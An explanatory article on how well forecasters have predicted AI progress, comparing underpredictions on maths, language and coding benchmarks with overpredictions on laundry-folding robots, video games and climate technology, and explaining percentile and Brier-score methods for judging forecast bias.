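# Which AI capabilities forecasters predicted too late and which too early

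## The claim, and how to tell whether a forecast was too high or too low

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and when. Several researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened. A common summary is that forecasters expected too little of AI, or expected it too late, on games, language, mathematics and coding tests, but expected too much too soon from driverless cars, robots and other real-world uses.

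Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, called this "the conventional wisdom" in a January 2026 review of her own 2025 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She contrasted benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) with real-world usefulness, and raised the point because her own errors were in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of the claim, which is that models become more impressive at about the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

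Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on some tasks, such as solving mathematics problems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of problems from contests for strong American high-school students. They predicted 12.7%, but the best system reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). Other predictions were too early, such as those about folding laundry. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that AI would be able to fold laundry as well as humans within five and a half years. Patrick Levermore (2023), who reviewed the survey's answers in February 2023, judged that AI still could not.

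The MATH forecast was an underprediction, meaning that AI achieved more than the median forecast, or achieved it sooner. The laundry forecast was an overprediction, meaning that AI achieved less, or achieved it later. The median is the middle value of a single forecast or of a group's forecasts, with half the weight on either side. "Underprediction" and "overprediction" are safer terms than "too low" and "too high", because a forecast date that is too late is a high number but a low estimate of AI progress.

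### Forecasts of a level

A level forecast predicts how high a score or quantity will be on a given date. The better ones include a range as well as a middle value. Cotra, for instance, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $110 billion for December 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. A true figure of $60 billion would therefore fall at the 20th percentile of her forecast, and one of $300 billion at the 80th.

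The percentile of the outcome shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. It equals 100 × F(x), where x is the actual result and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. A percentile near 100 means that nearly all of the forecaster's probability lay below the actual result, which is underprediction, and a percentile near 0 means overprediction. If a lower number is better on some measure, the scale has to be flipped first. Prieto (2023) did this in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* for perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

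A single percentile proves little, since even a perfect forecaster will see one outcome in twenty land above the 95th. The spread of percentiles over many questions is more informative. If a forecaster has the odds right, about one outcome in ten should land in each tenth of the forecast range, as measured by probability. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes how a bar chart of the percentiles looks when the forecasts are off. If they are biased, the bars rise towards one end. If they are too narrow, the bars often form a U, because many outcomes fall at both extremes. If they are too wide, the bars form a hump in the middle.

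The gap between a forecast and the result can mislead on its own, because how surprising it is depends on how sure the forecasters were. Steinhardt's forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, and the result was about 68%. That was in the far tail of their distribution, as the MATH result was, partly because the website capped how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, later estimated that without the cap there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range. He thought it very likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap affects how surprising the MMLU result looks, but not whether the forecast was too low.

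The following summer's results were well within the range that Steinhardt himself had forecast. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. His median forecast was therefore too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but neither result was far enough from the median to support a theory.

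The date of the resolution (the ruling on what actually happened, by which a forecast is scored) can matter as much as the forecast. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day of the contest's deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the most famous miss in this literature would have been much smaller.

### Forecasts of a date

A milestone forecast is a forecast of when a stated achievement will first happen. It is an underprediction if the achievement happens before the median forecast date, and an overprediction if it happens after. Where forecasters spread their probability over many dates, one can take the actual date's percentile here too, but the scale is reversed, because a low percentile now means the achievement came early.

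Every level has a value on the closing date, but a milestone may not have happened yet. If its median forecast date has passed, the milestone is late, though nobody yet knows by how much. If that date is still ahead, the milestone counts as neither early nor late.

In Levermore's table of 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, 22 had not happened, but only four of those were forecasting errors. The researchers surveyed had estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year and treated a milestone as due if its median forecast was five and a half years or less. Eight milestones were due by that rule, and four of them had happened. The other four, the laundry task and three video-game tasks, were overpredictions. The video-game results are evidence against the idea that people underestimated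 AI at games. Of the 24 milestones that were not yet due, six had happened anyway, including writing good Python code, which the researchers had expected to take ten years. The remaining 18 were still open.

A check made soon after a forecast will tend to find underprediction, because early arrivals can be counted immediately but late ones only after the median date has passed. This limits Cotra's mid-year scoring of her 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In August she could mark a task as done early but not as failed, since every deadline was 31 December. The wording of one prediction also made it hard to score. She had given about a 20% chance that an AI would write a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs,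 but several people told her that the agents could not yet explain the work well enough to write such a paper. Cotra called the prediction ambiguous and said that it felt beaten "in spirit".

The way a question is framed can also change a milestone forecast. When respondents to the 2016 survey were asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of creating a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When the question was how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%, rather than the 50% that would match the first answer. If such a song arrived in year eleven, the first answer would look about right and the second rather sceptical. Levermore found this effect in five of a sample of ten milestones from the survey, while three showed no difference and two showed the opposite effect.

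### The Brier score

Many evaluations report accuracy as a Brier score, which comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form, the score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question.

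A Brier score squares each forecast's error, which removes the sign, so the score alone cannot separate underprediction from overprediction. The researchers' medians scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. To check for bias, Levermore rescored the survey with every forecast 1.2 times longer, which gave 0.25, and then with every forecast 1.2 times shorter, which gave 0.24. Both scores were worse than the original, so the survey as a whole was not clearly biased in either direction.

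### One forecaster, two errors

That result can hold even if forecasts were far too high on some questions and far too low on others. At the start of one year, a hypothetical forecaster might predict two figures for the end of the next: the best AI score on a new test of reasoning about household tasks, and the number of household robots in regular use in one country.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Outcome | Percentile of outcome |
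|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 35% | 50% | 65% | 70% | about 96 |
| Robots in use | 4,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 | about 5 |

The forecaster underpredicted the score and overpredicted the number of robots in use. The two errors are in different units, but the percentiles make them comparable and show that they are about equally bad. The percentiles average close to 50, as an unbiased forecaster's would. If the forecaster had instead predicted when the 10,000th robot would go into use, the same mistake would have produced a date that was too early.

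Forecasts can look unbiased when pooled even if each one is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues simulate a forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, another always aims too low, and the third is centred correctly but too unsure. Over 10,000 rounds, the percentiles at which outcomes fall within the forecasts are spread almost evenly, although every forecast is wrong. An even spread is therefore necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient. Similarly, Prieto found no bias in the pooled results of a tournament with real questions about AI, but found some after sorting the results by subject. Anyone testing the conventional wisdom has to score forecasts about tests separately from forecasts about real-world uses.

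### Who makes the forecasts

The forecasts come from several kinds of forecaster, who differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Surveyed researchers, such as those of 2016, answer questionnaires about the future of their own field. Tournament crowds are users of forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Hypermind who compete on set questions, often for money. Steinhardt's contest, for example, offered $5,000 a question. Analysts usually score the crowd's combined forecast.

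Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They became known for forecasting geopolitics, and it is unclear how well that skill carries over to AI. In expert panels, specialists forecast a shared list of questions, sometimes in repeated rounds and sometimes alongside superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts.

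Company heads make forecasts in interviews and at product launches, often about their own products, most famously driverless cars. They tend to give a single date without a range, so we can't compute a percentile and can only check whether the capability arrived before or after that date. They may also have reasons for naming an early date that have little to do with what they believe.

This variety makes the MATH and laundry forecasts hard to compare. The MATH forecast was a level forecast about software, made less than a year ahead by a paid tournament crowd. The laundry forecast was a milestone forecast about a machine that has to handle cloth, made more than five years ahead by surveyed researchers. Any of these differences could explain why one forecast was too low and the other too high.

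The evidence first has to settle whether the pattern is real or whether people remember the misses that fit it and forget the rest. That takes sets of questions that someone fixed in advance and then scored in full. If the pattern is real, the next question is whether it holds within one group of forecasters. Perhaps cautious researchers make the underpredictions and optimistic company heads make the overpredictions, in which case the conventional wisdom mostly reflects who was forecasting. The survey that Epoch AI analysed is useful here because the same 421 people forecast both test scores and real-world effects. If one group does make both errors, the remaining question is what separates the underpredictions from the overpredictions. The division could be between tests and real-world use, between software and physical machines, or between what AI can do and how fast people adopt it. Revenue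 is a problem for the first explanation because it measures real-world use, yet Cotra's forecast of it for 2025 was much too low.

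## Tournament and panel forecasts of language, mathematics and coding tests

The best-documented cases of forecasters underestimating AI progress involve tests of language, mathematics and coding. Most of the evidence comes from Steinhardt's contest (opened in 2021), a 2022 tournament on global risks, and an expert panel surveyed regularly since 2025. In each case the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers.

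### What the tests ask

In 2021, Steinhardt's research group released MATH, a set of 12,500 math problems that require the solver to produce an answer rather than pick one from a list. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles someone can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The creators assumed that solvers would have no calculator, because a simple program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Steinhardt guessed that most people would score below 50% and that experts would score roughly 90%. The best models at first scored about 7%, and scores rose so slowly with model size that the creators thought real progress would need new methods.

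MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine, so random guessing scores about 25%. One physics question gives the acceleration of a dropped ball, then asks what the acceleration would be just after the ball left the hand if it were thrown downwards instead. The answer is the same, because only gravity acts on the ball after its release.

QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, often short stories or magazine articles. The question writers have read the whole passage, and searching for a matching sentence is often not enough to find the answer. A typical question might ask why a character deceived a friend, when the reasons are spread over several scenes.

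### The first results, June 2022

In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind. He chose four benchmarks and asked forecasters to predict the best score by any AI system on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 to divide among 60 to 70 participants over the four dates, so the average forecaster stood to earn about $20 per date on each benchmark. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected payment when they state the probabilities they believe.

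| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% range. On MATH, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The crowd expected scores to rise from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that he found this pace hard to believe. In 2022, AI came within two points of the crowd's forecast for 2025.

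Low pay and the website's cap on the width of forecasts might explain some of this, but Steinhardt had another forecast that avoided both problems. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 using a tool with no cap. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026, a score it had already reached in 2022. The Hypermind crowd's error was also not due to just a few poor contestants. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* reports that its author missed badly on two questions in the contest and still finished 70th of 146.

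Most of the MATH surprise came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record from about 7% to about 50%. The forecasters had in effect needed to predict whether someone would build such a model within a year. Their mistake about that one event does not show that they had misjudged a steady trend.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too optimistic, and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. This evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers had not recorded their forecasts.

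The crowd's one overprediction in the contest was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In the version Steinhardt used, an attacker changes the pixels slightly to make an image classifier fail, and the score is the share of pictures the classifier still gets right. Progress on this adversarial robustness seems to have been slower than the crowd expected, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI was becoming more capable faster than it was becoming safe. The evidence is thin, though, because the shortfall was under four points, the crowd had given such a result a reasonable probability, and this was the only question of its kind. The crowd's forecast was slightly too low on the video benchmark, where models have to recognise what people are doing with objects in short clips.

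### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts, based on a one-hour exercise with his research group, and published them with the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. By 30 June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best MMLU score, 86.4%. Both scores were close to the middle of his forecasts. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind's crowd had done worst.

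Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's post. In July their median forecast for MMLU the following summer was 72.5%. Existing methods could probably already do better, since Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published techniques would give 74.2%. The actual score again fell far outside the forecasters' range. A contestant who commented on Steinhardt's review blamed poorly informed traders and the website's display of current scores, which may have pulled their forecasts down. But on MATH, Hypermind's range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still included the result.

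Steinhardt had reached his MATH forecast by listing the ways in which models might improve and estimating the gain from each. Afterwards he attributed the 18-point rise as follows:

- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data
- 2 points from more data overall
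- minus 1 point from less training on mathematics in particular

He had foreseen most of these, but not the extra data or the possibility that one ingredient would get worse. Naming specific possible improvements seems to have helped him more than the current score helped Hypermind's crowd.

The question's rules also helped Steinhardt. The researchers who reached 69.6% had another method that added about ten points, but it did not count because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. With those points, his forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool for running code, but readers of his review disagreed about whether such a score should count.

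### Superforecasters and experts compared

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists, made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including three on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. The institute published the probability that each group had given to the result AI achieved, so the two groups can be compared.

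| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the results fell between about the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' predictions and between about the 57th and 79th percentiles of the experts'. The experts' forecasts were therefore too low, but not by a startling amount, and the QuALITY result was close to the middle of their predictions. Across these three results and AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave 24.6%. The same general improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the misses were not independent and are weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated ones would be.

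The superforecasters began even lower, with a first-stage 95th percentile of 55% for MATH in 2024, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed the Minerva result and that the experts may have known of it. One participant later cited Steinhardt's 2022 results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress", and the superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, but not by enough. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for the best MMLU score in 2024 was higher than the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile.

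These results also improved Steinhardt's opinion of how well people in his own profession forecast. His earlier impression had come from hallway conversations, but the experts did well when they gave formal forecasts with some money at stake. He acknowledged that experts who volunteer a forecast may be better forecasters than those who don't.

The tournament's participants underestimated progress on the AI tests but overestimated it for two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to fall in cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. The experts predicted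 more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on the AI tests and less accurate on the climate questions. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but did not clearly beat the trend rule.

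Extending a line through past scores would have been a poor way to forecast MATH, because one new system, Minerva, raised the score by about 40 points. Before Minerva, the line would have been almost flat. After Minerva, a straight line from 6.9% in August 2021 through 50.3% in June 2022 would have passed 100% in the middle of 2023.

### Coding problems and longer tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the institute reports the median of the experts' medians. That figure does not show the disagreement between experts, which accounts for about half of the total variation in their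 forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

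A reader pointed out under the institute's post that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the best four models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Luck matters with so few problems, but a model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right only about one time in twenty, if all the problems were equally hard. The forecast was almost certainly too low, but 15 problems are too few to show exactly how much better the models had become. The question also counts the highest score on any set, and the organisation behind the benchmark changes the problems over time, so an unusually easy set could raise the final result but a hard one couldn't lower it.

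In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons on software tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

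In under three weeks, the record had covered more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by the end of December. The question is about the longest horizon reached by then, so the result cannot be below 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median can therefore be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be too low by any amount. Any panelist who answered after 8 May could also have known about the new figure, so the earlier answers may have been lower.

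The panel has also predicted scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

### A Millennium Prize problem

One of the panel's mathematical forecasts is harder to score. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, only one of which had been solved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median expert's probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

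A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. Other sceptics argued that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Some thought that language models could not do creative mathematics at all.

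On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. OpenAI published it about two months after the end of the year and a half that Hassabis had mentioned, and ahead of his own company.

The 10% forecast is nonetheless a poor measure of what the experts thought AI could do. The question resolves only on credible reports from the Clay Institute, which awards the prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027 because he thought the two-year requirement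 made a positive resolution by then almost impossible. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI's progress than overestimating it.

If the question follows the prize rules, a solution from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028, and the answer for 2027 will be no. A 10% forecast would then earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But the question mentions only a Clay Institute report that a solution has been found, not a prize. If the institute confirms the solution by the end of 2027, the answer could be yes, and the same forecast would score 0.81.

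The forecast for 2040 is a better guide because a few years' delay for checking matters much less over such a long period. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would have solved or substantially helped to solve a problem by then. The question remains open, but if the probability rose steadily from 20% in 2030, it would reach 50% in about 2037. OpenAI's solution came well before that, even allowing several years for checking.

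In their first survey, the panel's experts gave on average a 28% chance to a "slow progress" scenario for the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. The Navier–Stokes result, in which AI agents solved a Millennium problem, fits that description poorly. However, the scenario also covers household robots and self-driving cars, and the panel will judge it as a whole in December 2030.

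### Have the errors become smaller?

How much the Hypermind crowd's error on MMLU grew from 2022 to 2023 depends partly on how it is measured. The crowd's forecast was 10.4 percentage points too low in 2022. If its July median of 72.5% is taken as the forecast for 2023, it was 13.9 points too low that year. Each point was a larger share of the remaining wrong answers in 2023 because the score was closer to 100%. In 2022 the best model gave about three-quarters as many wrong answers as the crowd had expected, and in 2023 it gave half as many as expected.

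One way to allow for the ceiling is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the MMLU error doubles from 0.44 to 0.88, the 2022 MATH error is 1.94, and the LiveCodeBench Pro error is 1.11. The LiveCodeBench Pro error is nearly three-fifths of the MATH error in log-odds, compared with about half in percentage points (19 against 37.6).

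The best score on record can't fall, which also limits how far a forecast can be too high. When the crowd predicted 12.7% on MATH and the record was 6.9%, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. On a new and difficult test, the average error in points will therefore tend towards underprediction even if the forecasters' medians are too low only half the time. Near the top of the scale, the imbalance reverses. The experts in the 2022 tournament predicted 80% on MATH for 2024, so their forecast could be at most 20 points too low. Forecasters may appear to improve because scores on a benchmark are close to the maximum, and then to get worse when researchers introduce a harder one. Measuring errors in percentiles instead of points avoids most of this distortion.

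AI nearly reached the crowd's 2025 forecast for MATH three years early, and it reached the experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro about five years early. The five-year figure is uncertain because the test used few programming problems. The experts also forecast growth in time horizon for the rest of 2026, and most of that growth happened in less than three weeks. These results don't suggest that forecasters have stopped underestimating the pace of progress, though the tests, groups and forecast periods differ.

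Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd showed in 2023 that good forecasts of these tests were possible. The superforecasters have at least moved in the right direction. Their forecasts were lower than the experts' in 2022, but by spring 2026 their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

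## Forecasts for Go, poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Some early forecasts about AI and games were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The idea that people underestimate AI at games comes mainly from the board game Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered years before most specialists expected. Researchers then moved on to games with hidden information, fast action and negotiation, where forecasts turned out differently.

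### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and both steps are much harder in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives Go about 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves over 80 turns in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²⁴ in chess. A chess program can also start scoring a position by adding up the value of the pieces. But the value of a Go stone depends on all the other stones and on which groups will survive, as IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explained in 2014.

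Forecasts for Go in the 1990s varied widely, and the pessimistic ones held up until about 2010. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans, a remark that the Deccan Herald later reprinted. The same year, the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan, the first of the expert amateur ranks. John Tromp, a Dutch amateur, thought the answers too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011, as computer-go.info recounts. Tromp won the bet at the end of 2010, then lost heavily to a different program in early 2012, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. A Taiwanese foundation had also offered more than $1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals on equal terms, but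 no one had claimed the prize when the foundation stopped its sponsorship after 2001.

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who worked on game-playing programs, correctly predicted 1997 as the year a computer would first beat the world chess champion in a match. He predicted that a computer would do the same in Go in about 2035. He explained in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that strong Go players often can't say why one position is better than another, except that the stones have "better shape". He reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress if experts could not tell them what to program.

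By 2014 some specialists had become more optimistic. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose group built Go programs, told IEEE Spectrum that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat the grand masters in his lifetime, but now thought it could plausibly happen soon. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, the creator of the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that beating a top player would take ten years. *Wired* published his guess and warned that it "may prove too optimistic" (Oremus 2016, *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*).

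The results available at the time allowed for an earlier date. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones a program needs to beat a professional is a measure of its strength. Programs beat professionals with nine extra stones in 2008, seven in 2010, four in 2012 and three in June 2013. If they had kept improving by 1.2 stones a year, they would have won without extra stones around the end of 2015. But these were exhibition games, and the British Go Association doubted how seriously the professionals took them. A match in October 2015 was also good evidence against such fast progress. The German amateur champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut beat Zen, one of the strongest programs, by three games to one with no extra stones.

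That same month AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (the top rank is 9 dan), though Fan won two of their five faster, informal games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee had said before the match that he was confident of winning "at least this time". An improved version won 60 fast online games against top professionals without a loss, then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore dates top human-level play to 2017. Measured from the Lee match, Coulom's forecast was about eight years too late and Levy's about nineteen. Measured from the Ke Jie match, they were about seven and eighteen years too late.

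Levy's objection did not apply to AlphaGo because nobody had to explain good play to it. DeepMind trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the move an expert would make. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier programs. The researchers then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used the resulting games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo used the first network to narrow the choice of moves and the second to judge positions, and a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Levy said his forecast failed because he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis would take up computer Go.

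Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and people often cite this as proof that forecasters did badly. They cited three sources, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A researcher who said "at least a decade" in 2000 or 2002 was right, so only the 2014 source, the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess, supports the claim that experts were wrong. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* adds a little support. It reported just before the Lee match that AI researchers had not expected such progress for another ten years or so.

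### Poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, whereas Go players see the whole board. Bets give away information about those cards, so a program that bets only on good hands is easy to beat. It has to bluff at the right rate. In January 2016 Oremus suggested no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, as the next challenge after Go. A program had already solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, but professionals had beaten a no-limit program from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015.

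AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that machine-learning researchers gave a median forecast of three years for AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. They answered in May and June 2016, two or three months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo may have influenced all their forecasts about games.

In January 2017, seven months after the survey, Libratus, also from Carnegie Mellon, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands. But a tournament table usually has more than two players, and methods for two players don't extend easily to more. Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables in results published in July 2019. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, and every player began each hand with the same number of chips.

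Pluribus arrived almost exactly at the researchers' median date. It never entered the World Series, where stacks grow and shrink and thousands of players compete. Levermore still counted the milestone as met, which seems fair because the milestone required only play good enough to win, and amateurs have won the main event with some luck.

### StarCraft and Dota

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Most of the map is hidden until a player scouts it, and the benefit of an early decision may come only many minutes later. In the survey, the median forecast was that AI working from a video of the screen would take five years to beat the best human players at least half the time. In January 2017 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast an easier milestone, giving an even chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player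 by the end of 2018.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to nil each in December 2018, within three weeks of Brundage's deadline. DeepMind announced the results in January. The version that won could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. Komincz later beat a version that used a camera in a live game.

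In October 2019 DeepMind reported on a later version of AlphaStar, with a camera view and a limit on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. That is short of beating the best players half the time. AlphaStar also received a list of units and their properties from the game's software, so it did not have to recognise them in a video. Levermore ruled in February 2023 that AI had not met the survey's milestone. AlphaStar was on time for Brundage's forecast but did not meet the survey's milestone, so whether a game forecast is judged correct can depend heavily on the conditions in the question.

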